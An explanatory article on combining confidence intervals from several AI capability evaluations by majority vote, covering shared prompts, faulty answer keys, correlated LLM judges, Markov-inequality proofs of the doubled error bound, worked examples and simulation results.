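# Combining confidence intervals from AI capability evaluations by majority vote when evaluators share data

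## What does a confidence interval for an AI capability promise?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions or repair faulty software. Developers, government institutes and private testing firms all run these tests. Each test has a limited number of questions, so a careful evaluator reports the score with a confidence interval, a range (say, 65.5% to 74.5%) that should contain the model's true success rate.

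Several evaluators often test the same model, and a regulator or safety team then wants to combine their confidence intervals into one. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) studies a simple rule that keeps the values that lie in more than half of the intervals. The rule's guarantee holds even when the evaluators used the same data in unknown ways. No published capability evaluation appears to have used the rule yet. Whether it would be useful for these evaluations depends first on what each interval guarantees by itself.

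### From prompts to an interval

Suppose a team wants to know how well a model answers university chemistry questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers guidance for such teams. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The team first chooses its prompts, which are the questions or tasks it will give the model. These usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set that somebody else has written. The team then works on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and effort to bring out what the model can do. It tries different instructions and settings on some of the prompts and keeps the rest for the final run, since tuning on the final prompts would distort the score.

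In the final run, the team collects the model's responses, often several per prompt, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. A grader then marks each response. The grader may be a short program that compares the response with an answer key, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model with a marking scheme. The score is the average mark.

Say there are 400 prompts with one response each, and 280 responses are correct. The score is 70%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard recipe for the interval. With score *s* and *n* prompts, the standard error, a measure of how far the score typically strays by chance, is

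√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/400) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which gives 65.5% to 74.5%. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve that averages over many independent questions approximately follow.

Independence matters even for a single evaluator. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, a model that misreads one passage can get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

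### What the 95% refers to

The target quantity is the one true number that an interval should contain. Coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the whole study, that the interval contains this number. If the chemistry evaluation were independently repeated a thousand times from start to finish, a procedure with 95% coverage would produce about 950 intervals that contain the target quantity and about 50 that miss it. The error level, α, is the largest allowed probability of a miss, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval.

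The 95% therefore describes the procedure. Once the team has computed the interval of 65.5% to 74.5%, nothing random remains, and the target quantity either lies in that range or does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* makes the same distinction between a random procedure and the fixed interval it produces.

Suppose one evaluator reports an interval of 60% to 66% and another reports 70% to 76% for the same target quantity. Both procedures may well have 95% coverage. But the intervals do not overlap, so they cannot each have a 95% probability of containing the quantity, because the probabilities would add up to 190%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found coverage misread as this probability even in research on how well people understand statistics, where one team presented a version of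 the misreading as the correct answer.

Coverage also depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, recall that Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals, claimed this property for intervals "computed from valid models". For AI evaluations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the standard method by simulation. They picked a true accuracy for an imaginary model, generated test results from it, computed an interval and checked whether it contained that accuracy. They did this for 80,000 simulated data sets of 3 to 100 questions.

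With 100 questions, the intervals labelled 95% covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, so the real error level was 0.075. If the model gets every question right, the method returns an interval of zero width. An older formula, the Wilson score interval, had coverage much closer to its stated level in the same tests. Any rule for merging intervals relies on their stated α, so if that α is understated, the error level of the merged result is understated too.

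### Accuracy on which questions?

"The model's accuracy on chemistry" can mean two numbers, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on the fixed prompts of one benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of prompts that the benchmark stands for.

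In an invented example, half of all chemistry questions are easy for a model, which gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with a success rate of 30%. The model's generalised accuracy is 60%. If a benchmark of ten prompts happens to contain seven easy questions and three hard ones, benchmark accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%, which is 12 percentage points higher.

If an evaluator collects a thousand responses to each of the ten prompts, the interval for benchmark accuracy shrinks to roughly 71.3% to 72.7%. This interval contains the benchmark accuracy of 72% but misses the generalised accuracy of 60%, and more responses to the same prompts would not help. An interval for generalised accuracy has to allow for the chance selection of seven easy prompts. Miller's method, applied to the ten average marks, gives about 54% to 90%, but ten prompts are too few to trust the method.

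If the study were repeated, benchmark accuracy would be measured on new responses to the same prompts, and generalised accuracy on responses to new prompts. The 400-prompt interval above is for generalised accuracy, since the recipe treats the questions as random draws from a larger population. NIST's announcement of the report illustrates the difference with GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The intervals for generalised accuracy are wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. On this benchmark, the simple recipe gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy, but they are wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

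### What evaluators share

Two evaluators' errors are correlated when the same chance event pushes both of their scores in the same direction. This can happen in many ways in AI testing.

Prompts are the most obvious thing evaluators share. Many evaluators use the software packages Inspect and Moonshot, which come with public benchmarks. Sometimes the sharing is deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two cybersecurity benchmarks on the same two models, starting from a common baseline of ten attempts per task and equal limits on the length of each attempt. If a benchmark is easier than the population of prompts it represents, everyone who uses it overestimates generalised accuracy. In the invented example, three evaluators with the same ten prompts would all report something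 near 72%. Shared prompts don't cause this error in estimates of benchmark accuracy, because benchmark accuracy is defined on those prompts, and evaluators who each collect new responses have independent random errors.

That separate luck disappears when evaluators grade the same recorded responses. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the tests and experts elsewhere annotated the results. Australia, Japan and Korea checked the annotations of the English responses. In the cybersecurity results, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks in the Intercode benchmark. The outcome of a single attempt at one of those tasks therefore depended partly on luck, and evaluators who score the same recorded attempt all share that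 luck.

A faulty answer key affects everyone who grades with it. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard questions, and could confirm only 668 as they stood. They corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version. Coding benchmarks use hidden software tests instead of an answer key, and these tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular benchmark, are broken. In one task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

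A wrong answer key is worse than shared bad luck because it stays wrong in every repetition of the study. The 400-prompt interval reaches 4.5 points either side of the score. If a faulty key lowered the expected score by 7 points, the interval would contain the right value in only about one repetition in seven, so its α would be far above 0.05. A second evaluator using the same key would have its expected score shifted in the same direction.

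LLM judges also tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. As a result, each judge in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself. All evaluators who use the same judge share its bias.

Choosing different judges helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often ten LLM judges made errors on the same cases when picking the better of two responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the paper's calculation, the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. For three leading models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56. The figures may not apply exactly to marking exam answers, which is a different task, but the judges would probably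 still share blind spots.

Finally, if several evaluators adopt the same elicitation set-up (instructions, tools and time limits) and it suits the model badly, they will all underestimate the model's capability. In the joint exercise, the two models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that these bugs may have lowered the success rates. An outside evaluator who copied the test environment would have copied the bugs too.

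### One interval from several

The person who combines the results often knows little of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs and record every setting, but evaluators can do this without publishing the logs. The same guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private, because a model that has seen the prompts in training will score too high on them. The person combining the results may therefore receive only a handful of intervals. Gasparin and Ramdas start from this situation, in which several parties each process some public and some private data and report one interval.

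Guessing how much data evaluators share is risky. Suppose five evaluators report 95% intervals of equal width, and the combiner averages them as if they were independent, which shortens the interval by a factor of √5. If all five graded the same responses with the same key, their intervals would be identical and averaging would add no information. The shortened interval would be reported as a 95% interval but have coverage of about 62%.

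Two ways of combining intervals don't require such a guess. Suppose we have *K* intervals for the same quantity, each with coverage of at least 1 − α.

One way to combine *K* intervals is to take their intersection, the values that all of them contain. The intersection misses the target quantity if any of the intervals does. By the Bonferroni inequality, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most *K*α, so the intersection has a coverage of at least 1 − *K*α. With 95% intervals, this guarantees 75% coverage for five intervals, 50% for ten, and 0% for twenty.

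The intersection of five 95% intervals may have higher coverage than the guaranteed 75%. Its coverage is 95% if the intervals are identical and about 77% if they are independent. But if no two intervals ever miss in the same repetition, the intersection fails in exactly 5 × 5% = 25% of repetitions, and someone who sees only the intervals cannot rule that case out.

The other way is the union, all values that at least one interval contains. It misses only if every interval misses, so its coverage is at least 1 − α whatever the evaluators shared, and usually it is much higher. The price is width. Take five invented intervals, each 9 points wide like the one for the chemistry test:

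| Evaluator | Interval |
|---|---|
| A | 62% to 71% |
| B | 65% to 74% |
| C | 66% to 75% |
| D | 67% to 76% |
| E | 70% to 79% |

The intersection runs from 70% to 71%. It looks very precise, but its guaranteed coverage is only 75%. The union runs from 62% to 79%, which is 17 points wide, nearly twice the width of any single interval. Adding a sixth evaluator's interval could never make the union narrower.

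## How does a majority vote merge intervals, and what does it guarantee?

A majority vote keeps a value if more than half of the intervals contain it, which for the five evaluators above means at least three. The lowest such value is 66%, which lies in the intervals of A, B and C, since 65% lies only in those of A and B. The highest is 75%, so the majority-vote set runs from 66% to 75%. It is 9 points wide, like each of the original intervals, whereas the intersection was 1 point wide and the union 17.

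For *K* intervals, Gasparin and Ramdas define the majority-vote set as all values *s* with

(number of intervals that contain *s*) / *K* > 1/2.

The majority vote keeps a value only if it lies in more than half of the intervals. With four evaluators, it must lie in at least three. With two, it must lie in both, so the merged set is the intersection of the two intervals.

If each interval contains the target quantity with probability at least 1 − α, then by the central theorem on majority-vote merging, the majority-vote set contains it with probability at least 1 − 2α. For 95% intervals, that probability is at least 90%. The theorem holds under arbitrary dependence, meaning it requires no assumption about how the evaluators' errors are related.

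### Why the error level at most doubles

If the whole five-evaluator study were repeated 1,000 times, each evaluator's 95% interval would miss the target quantity in at most about 50 repetitions, so the five evaluators together would produce at most 250 misses. The vote fails only in a repetition where at least three intervals miss. Since each failure includes at least three of the 250 misses, the vote can fail in at most 83 repetitions, or 8.3%. This bound holds even when evaluators share data, because sharing can change how the misses cluster without raising their maximum total.

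The formal proof replaces this bookkeeping with Markov's inequality. If a random quantity *X* is never negative, then for any positive number *a* the probability that *X* is at least *a* is at most E[*X*]/*a*, where E[*X*] is the expected value of *X*. (If *X* reached 10 more than a fifth of the time, its average would have to exceed 2.) The steps are:

1. Let φₖ equal 1 if interval *k* misses the target quantity and 0 if it contains it. The expected value of φₖ is the probability of a miss, which is at most α.
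2. Let *M* be the sum of all the φₖ, that is, the number of intervals that miss. The majority-vote set misses the target quantity exactly when *M* ≥ *K*/2.
3. By Markov's inequality, P(*M* ≥ *K*/2) ≤ E[*M*]/(*K*/2) = 2E[*M*]/*K*.
4. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so E[*M*] ≤ *K*α.
5. Together, P(*M* ≥ *K*/2) ≤ 2*K*α/*K* = 2α.

Only step 4 combines the evaluators' errors, and its rule for sums holds whether or not they are independent. Assuming independence would allow an exact calculation in place of step 3. The number of misses would then follow the binomial distribution, and the probability that three or more of five 95% intervals miss would be about 0.12%. Without the assumption, the bound is 8.3%, roughly seventy times as high.

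Cherubin (2018), in *Majority vote ensembles of conformal predictors*, worked out both versions for classifiers that output a set of candidate labels with a coverage guarantee. By Cherubin's formulas, if five classifiers are to have a merged error level of 5%, each may err about 19% of the time if they are independent, but only 3% of the time if they may be dependent in any way. Cherubin tested both versions on images of handwritten digits. When three classifiers learned from the same features and their errors were correlated, the version for independent classifiers exceeded its error limit, while the version for dependent classifiers stayed well under its own.

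### When the vote does as badly as it can

The bookkeeping argument gave 8.3% for five evaluators, which is better than the 10% of the theorem. The reason is that half of five is 2.5, and the number of misses must be whole. With an odd number of evaluators the vote fails only if (*K* + 1)/2 intervals miss, and dividing *K*α by this number gives a sharper bound on the error:

2α*K*/(*K* + 1).

For 95% intervals, this bound is 7.5% with three evaluators, 8.3% with five and 8.75% with seven, and it approaches 10% as the odd number grows. With any even number, it is 10%. Adding a fourth evaluator to three therefore raises the bound from 7.5% to 10%, because two misses out of four are enough for the vote to exclude the true value.

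The bound for an odd number of evaluators can't be lowered without further assumptions, because some error patterns reach it. The following pattern does so with three evaluators and α = 0.05.

| Outcome | Probability | Majority-vote set |
|---|---|---|
| All three intervals contain the target quantity | 92.5% | contains it |
| A and B miss, C contains it | 2.5% | misses it |
| A and C miss, B contains it | 2.5% | misses it |
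| B and C miss, A contains it | 2.5% | misses it |

Each evaluator misses in two of the four rows, so each has an error level of exactly 5%. The vote misses in three rows, so its error level is 7.5%. This is as high as it can be here, because misses always occur in pairs. Two misses are enough to make the vote miss, so one alone would have no effect and a third would add nothing.

Pairwise sharing could produce something close to this. Suppose A and B use one batch of recorded responses, A and C a second, and B and C a third. Each batch has a 2.5% chance of being badly misleading, in which case both of its users miss. If the batches go wrong independently, each evaluator misses in 4.9% of repetitions and the vote in 7.3%. This example is unrealistic in letting one misleading batch make both of its users miss. A real score averages over many responses, and ordinary correlation between such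 averages usually raises the vote's miss rate much less.

The table is an instance of what Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, call the pattern of failure. They studied classifiers that vote on a label, where the same arithmetic applies. In an earlier paper, *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva and colleagues listed all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each label 6 of 10 objects correctly. The majority vote was more accurate than it would be with three independent classifiers in 12 of them, as accurate as a single classifier in 11, and less accurate than a single classifier in 5, with a low of 40%. If three classifiers each label 18 of 20 objects correctly, the majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 100%. At 85%, the majority's error rate is 15%, compared with 10% for each classifier, which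 is the same factor of 1.5 as in the table.

The 28 cases show that the worst pattern is one of many, but counting cases doesn't show how often each occurs, and the paper leaves that open. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) describes the factor-of-two bound for classifiers as tight but says it "does not provide useful information in practice". That is fair for classifiers, since the point of combining them is to beat the average one. Someone merging confidence intervals only needs to know that merging has not badly reduced the coverage.

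### From p-values to intervals

The mathematics goes back to Rüger's 1978 paper on significance tests, *Das maximale Signifikanzniveau des Tests*. Rüger considered a rule that rejects a hypothesis if at least *k* of *n* tests reject it, and calculated the smallest upper bound on the rule's error when only each test's error level is known. Rüger also found that the bound stays the same if "at least *k*" becomes "exactly *k*". The table above has the "exactly *k*" form, with two misses in every bad row.

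A p-value measures how compatible the data are with a hypothesis, and a small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis. Rüger's bound implies that twice the median of several p-values is also a valid p-value, however dependent the tests are. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give the general form, in which the *k*-th smallest of *K* p-values is multiplied by *K*/*k*. If five evaluators test the hypothesis that a model's accuracy is 60% and obtain p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, the third smallest is 0.03, and the combined p-value is 0.03 × 5/3 = 0.05.

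A 95% interval can be read as the set of values that a test would not reject at the 5% level. A majority vote on intervals therefore removes a value when at least half of the evaluators' tests would reject it. Intervals are easier to work with because evaluators publish them, while few publish a p-value for every possible accuracy.

Cherubin applied the vote to sets of labels. Solari and Djordjilović (2021), in *Multi Split Conformal Prediction*, used it for prediction intervals, which should contain a future observation instead of a fixed quantity. Their method splits one data set at random many times, so the resulting intervals are dependent. Gasparin and Ramdas unified these results for any kind of uncertainty set and added weights, randomised versions and bounds on width. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Coverage in Combined Prediction Sets with Weighted p-values*,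 still describe 1 − 2α as the typical worst-case coverage when one merges sets with 1 − α coverage, which means the error rate can double.

### Computing the merged interval

Take five new invented evaluators whose 95% intervals agree less well:

- Evaluator 1: 42% to 54%
- Evaluator 2: 45% to 57%
- Evaluator 3: 47% to 59%
- Evaluator 4: 50% to 62%
- Evaluator 5: 60% to 72%

Gasparin and Ramdas give a quicker method than testing a fine grid of values. The number of intervals that cover a value can change only at an endpoint, so it is enough to sort the ten endpoints, count the intervals that cover each stretch between neighbouring endpoints, and join adjacent stretches covered by a majority.

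| Stretch | Evaluators whose intervals cover it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 42% to 45% | 1 | 1 |
| 45% to 47% | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 47% to 50% | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 50% to 54% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 54% to 57% | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 57% to 59% | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 59% to 60% | 4 | 1 |
| 60% to 62% | 4, 5 | 2 |
| 62% to 72% | 5 | 1 |

Three stretches are each covered by at least three intervals, and they join to form a majority-vote set of 47% to 57%. The set is 10 points wide, slightly narrower than the 12-point inputs. A program should also check the endpoints, because closed intervals that only touch share a single value. This matters when evaluators round their results to whole percentages.

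For intervals of equal width, a shortcut is to use the interval with the median midpoint, which Gasparin and Ramdas call the median of midpoints. The five midpoints here are 48%, 51%, 53%, 56% and 66%, so the shortcut gives evaluator 3's interval, which runs from 47% to 59% and is centered on 53%. With an even number of evaluators, the shortcut uses the overlap of the two middle intervals. The result always contains the whole majority-vote set, so its coverage is at least as high. In this example it also includes the values between 57% and 59%, which lie in only two of the five intervals. The two methods give the same set whenever all the intervals have a value in common.

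A similar shortcut works for intervals of unequal width if the number of evaluators is odd. It uses the interval from the median lower endpoint to the median upper endpoint. This interval contains every value in the majority-vote set, because any such value has at least (*K* + 1)/2 lower endpoints at or below it and at least (*K* + 1)/2 upper endpoints at or above it.

### Split and empty results

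The majority-vote set need not be a single interval. Suppose three evaluators report 40% to 70%, 42% to 48% and 60% to 66%. The values that lie in two of the three intervals form two separate ranges, 42% to 48% and 60% to 66%. If a report needs one range, the combiner can fill the gap and give 42% to 66%, which can't reduce coverage because it only adds values.

The set can also be empty. With the intervals 20% to 30%, 50% to 60% and 80% to 90%, for example, no value lies in two of them. An empty set always misses the target quantity, so it can occur in at most 7.5% of repetitions if the three intervals are valid 95% intervals for the same quantity. An empty result is therefore a reason to doubt those premises before attributing it to chance. The median of midpoints would return 50% to 60% here with no sign of a problem, so it is worth computing the exact set even when this shortcut is available.

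Neither result can occur if all the intervals share at least one value. Moving outwards from a shared value, some intervals end but no new ones begin, so the number of intervals containing each value never rises, and the values that pass the vote form one unbroken range. In a simulation by Gasparin and Ramdas with 20 dependent prediction intervals per run, fewer than 1% of 10,000 runs gave a split result. But their 20 intervals came from one method with 20 different settings, applied to the same data. Evaluators who differ in elicitation and grading will probably disagree more often.

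### Asking for more or less than half

The combiner can also set the bar higher or lower than a majority. For a threshold τ between 0 and 1, Gasparin and Ramdas keep the values that lie in more than a share τ of the intervals. The set then misses the target quantity only if at least a share 1 − τ of the intervals miss it, and Markov's inequality gives a coverage of at least

1 − α/(1 − τ).

With five 95% intervals, "more than a share of 0.4" means at least three, "more than 0.6" means at least four, and so on. Applied to evaluators 1 to 5, the possible thresholds give these results:

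| Intervals required | τ | Guaranteed coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 0 | 95% | 42% to 72% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 93.75% | 45% to 59% and 60% to 62% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.4 | 91.7% | 47% to 57% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 87.5% | 50% to 54% |
| 5 (intersection) | 0.8 | 75% | empty |

The union and the intersection are thus the two extremes of the same family of voting rules. Using a majority vote instead of the union reduces the width from 30 points to 10 and lowers the guaranteed coverage by 3.3 points. Requiring four out of five intervals to agree reduces the width by another 6 points and the guaranteed coverage by another 4.2. Whoever combines the intervals must choose the threshold in advance, because none of these guarantees hold if they try all five thresholds and report the most convenient result.

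### More evaluators do not make the result more precise

A majority is the lowest threshold that guarantees a result no wider than the widest input interval. Any two values in the majority-vote set each lie in more than half of the intervals, so at least one interval contains both. They are therefore no further apart than the width of that interval. With a lower threshold, the result can be wider than every input. If two evaluators report 40% to 50% and two report 50% to 60%, keeping every value that lies in at least two of the four intervals gives 40% to 60%, twice the width of any input.

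Gasparin and Ramdas also show that the majority-vote set is at most twice as wide as the average input. Each value in the set lies in more than half of the intervals, so the widths of the *K* inputs add up to at least *K*/2 times the width of the set. The set can come close to this limit when a bare majority of the intervals are wide and the others are tiny. If three evaluators report the same 12-point interval and two report intervals of almost no width, the average width is about 7.2 points and the vote can return all 12.

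A majority vote can return a set wider than the average of the intervals it merges. Gasparin and Ramdas give the example of three nested intervals with widths of 10, 8 and 3. The vote returns the middle one, with a width of 8. Picking one of the three at random gives an average width of 7 and keeps the full coverage of 1 − α, while the vote guarantees only 1 − 2α, or slightly more with an odd number of evaluators.

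Majority voting does not provide the narrower interval that usually comes from collecting more data. Suppose five evaluators each test the chemistry model on 400 prompts of their own and obtain intervals 9 points wide. If the evaluators are independent, pooling the 2,000 prompts would give an interval about 4 points wide. The majority-vote set is exactly 9 points wide as long as the five intervals have a value in common, and the same would be true with 51 or 501 evaluators. Independent evidence would raise the actual coverage to about 99.9% with five evaluators, but whoever combines the intervals could not claim this without assuming independence.

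The guaranteed coverage falls as evaluators join, from 95% for one to 92.5% for three and 91.7% for five. To restore it to 95%, each evaluator has to report a wider interval. For an odd number of evaluators *K*, Cherubin's formula multiplies the desired error level by (*K* + 1)/(2*K*). To get a merged error level of 5% from five evaluators, each needs an error level of 3%, which means reporting a 97% interval. In the standard recipe, the factor 1.96 becomes 2.17, so every interval is about 11% wider. The 400-prompt interval grows from 65.5%–74.5% to 65.0%–75.0%. Solari and Djordjilović halve the desired error level for any number of intervals. This gives 97.5% intervals, which are 14% wider than the 95% ones, an increase they call "small but not negligible".

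### When some evaluators are less reliable

A majority vote offers some protection against an evaluator who has, for example, misread the marking scheme and always reports an interval far from the truth. Choosing one evaluator in advance and ignoring the rest gives 95% coverage if that evaluator's interval is valid, but zero coverage if that evaluator has made such a mistake.

Suppose evaluator 5's interval always misses the true value, while the other four are valid 95% intervals. The vote fails if at least three of the five miss, which now requires only two misses among the other four. Those four average at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 misses, and each failure requires at least two, so the vote fails at most 10% of the time. One worthless interval among five therefore reduces the guaranteed coverage from 91.7% to 90%, and the combiner need not know which one it is. With two worthless intervals,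 one miss among the remaining three is enough for the vote to fail, and the guarantee drops to 85%. With three, there is no guarantee, so a faulty answer key shared by three of the five evaluators can make the vote fail even if the other two are careful.

This reasoning sets aside the least reliable evaluators and counts misses among the rest. Rüger's bound allows for unequal error levels, and *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) notes that ordering the probabilities this way gives the tightest bound under arbitrary dependence.

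If the combiner has reason to trust some evaluators more than others, they can count for more. Gasparin and Ramdas give each interval a weight *w*ₖ, with weights that add up to 1, and keep the values for which the intervals that contain them have a total weight above 1/2. If interval *k* has its own error level αₖ, the coverage is at least

1 − 2(*w*₁α₁ + *w*₂α₂ + … ),

where the sum runs over all the intervals. The proof is the same as before, with a weighted sum of misses in place of the plain count. In words, the error is at most twice the weighted average of the error levels. Four intervals with an error level of 5% and one with 20% have an average level of 8% under equal weights, so the formula guarantees 84%. If the doubtful interval gets a weight of 0.04 and the others 0.24 each, the guarantee rises to 88.8%. The formula also holds when nobody knows the true levels, although the combiner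 then has no number to quote. For an equal vote, the counting argument is sharper and gives 90% in this example.

Weights can change the result considerably. Suppose evaluator 4 in the worked example wrote fresh prompts, and the combiner gives it a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each. A value now passes if it lies in evaluator 4's interval and at least one other. (The other four could also outvote evaluator 4, but no value lies in all of their intervals.) The result is two intervals, 50% to 59% and 60% to 62%, whereas the equal vote gave 47% to 57%. If all five evaluators' intervals are valid 95% intervals, the formula guarantees 90% coverage for the two resulting intervals together.

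The combiner must fix the weights before seeing the intervals, because the proof treats each weight as a constant and fails if a weight depends on the same chance variation that produced the interval. Giving the most weight to the narrowest interval breaks this rule, since an interval can be narrow by chance, like the zero-width interval from a perfect score. Suppose all the weight goes to the narrowest of five intervals, each interval is the narrowest whenever it misses, and no two miss together. The combined interval then misses in 25% of repetitions, as often as the intersection of the five does in its worst case. Weights can safely depend on the planned number of prompts or on an earlier audit of the answer keys, as long as the combiner writes them down before any results arrive.

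## How much coverage is lost when valid intervals are correlated?

A majority vote over five 95% intervals guarantees at least 91.7% coverage, but its actual coverage is usually higher. How much higher depends on how often several intervals miss in the same repetition. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume that each interval misses the target quantity in exactly 5% of repetitions.

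If five 95% intervals are independent, their majority vote covers the true value about 99.9% of the time. If they are identical, the vote returns that interval, with 95% coverage. Coverage drops below 95% only if the misses cluster so that just enough intervals miss together for the vote to miss too.

With two evaluators, correlation raises coverage. The vote returns the overlap of their two 95% intervals, which has 90% coverage if the intervals never miss together, 90.25% if they are independent and 95% if they are identical. The vote can therefore never have higher coverage than one evaluator's interval alone.

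### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose five evaluators report intervals of equal width, their errors follow a bell curve, and the errors of any two have the same correlation ρ. The median-of-midpoints shortcut gives a merged interval that is as wide as a single interval and centred on the median of the five scores. This interval misses the target quantity if the median is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it.

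To see how often this happens, split each evaluator's error into a part common to all five and a part of its own. In units of one standard error,

error of evaluator *k* = √ρ × *Z* + √(1 − ρ) × *E*ₖ,

where *Z* and the five *E*ₖ are independent draws from the standard bell curve. Taking the median leaves the common part unchanged and reduces only the separate parts. The median of five independent draws has a variance of about 0.287, so the variance of the median score's error is

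ρ + 0.287 × (1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.5 this is 0.643, which gives a standard deviation of 0.802. The limit of 1.96 is then 2.44 standard deviations away, and a bell curve goes beyond that in about 1.5% of repetitions. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the median's error | Coverage of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 98.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
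| 0.9 | 0.93 | 95.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 95.0% |

Suppose each of five evaluators scores 400 recorded responses to different prompts, and 200 of these responses are common to all five. Half of the scores in each average are then the same, so ρ is 0.5. With 360 common responses, ρ is 0.9.

Errors are less correlated when evaluators share all their prompts but collect their own responses. In the invented chemistry example, with success rates of 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, a single mark has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.3² = 0.09 comes from question difficulty. For estimates of generalised accuracy, ρ is therefore 0.09/0.24 = 0.375, and the vote's coverage is about 99.2%.

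In this model, coverage never falls below 95% with an odd number of evaluators, because the median varies no more than a single score. Coverage can fall slightly below 95% when the number is even, because a majority then requires at least one more than half of the intervals. With four evaluators, it drops to about 94.6% when ρ is near 0.95.

### Three prompt pools that nearly reach the worst case

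Coverage depends on more than correlation. In the earlier example with three evaluators, each pair shared one of three data pools, and one bad pool made both evaluators' intervals miss the true value.

The pools go wrong independently, and each interval depends on two of them. For each interval to have an error rate of exactly 5%, each pool must be sound with probability √0.95. The vote succeeds only if all three pools are sound, which happens with probability 0.95^1.5 ≈ 0.926. It therefore fails 7.4% of the time, just under the 7.5% bound.

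The model is stylised, and ordinary chance would reduce coverage much less under the same sharing. If each pool contains 200 prompts, each evaluator has 400 and shares half of them, along with the recorded responses, with each of the others. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the majority vote misses the true value only 2.1% of the time. A pool of 200 would have to be off by 9 points to shift a 400-prompt score by 4.5 points on its own. At a success rate of 70%, chance alone produces an error that large in about 0.6% of repetitions.

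The 7.4% failure rate therefore requires occasional large faults, such as a pool that happens to come entirely from one unusual textbook, and intervals wide enough to cover every other source of error. With five evaluators, the equivalent design has ten pools, one for each group of three evaluators, and the vote fails 8.2% of the time against a bound of 8.3%. Five organisations are unlikely to share prompts in this pattern by accident.

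More plausibly, most of the evaluators share nearly everything. If three of five report the same interval, they outvote the other two, and the merged result is their interval, with 95% coverage. *Conformalized Super Learner* (Wu, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for when the majority's intervals are similar but not identical. The paper derives it for forecasting models, but the reasoning also applies to evaluators.

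Suppose evaluators A, B and C grade the same responses with slightly different marking schemes, while D and E work separately. D and E aren't a majority, so the vote can fail only if at least one of the intervals from A, B and C misses the target quantity. If A's interval misses in 5% of repetitions, and B's and C's each differ from A's in whether they contain the target in 0.5%, the vote fails in at most 5% + 0.5% + 0.5% = 6% of repetitions, however often D's and E's intervals miss.

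### Simulations of merged prediction sets

Most published tests of the vote use prediction sets. In the simulation with 20 intervals per run mentioned earlier, Gasparin and Ramdas generated data sets of 100 observations with 120 possible predictors, only ten of which affected the outcome. They computed the 95% intervals by running the lasso, a regression method that can drop weak predictors, at 20 penalty settings. The merged set contained the new observation 97% of the time, above the guaranteed 90%.

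The researchers also used voice recordings from people with early Parkinson's disease to predict scores on a standard symptom scale. They used four methods to build 95% prediction intervals, each from 5,000 observations, and checked the intervals on another 875.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 95.8% | 40.1 |
| Lasso | 96.0% | 40.2 |
| Random forest | 94.9% | 13.3 |
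| Neural network | 96.1% | 32.5 |
| Majority vote | 95.1% | 29.5 |

The vote lost almost no coverage, although its guarantee was again only 90%. But its intervals were more than twice as wide as the random forest's, which had similar coverage. With four methods, a value needs three votes to be included, so one precise method cannot make the result narrow by itself.

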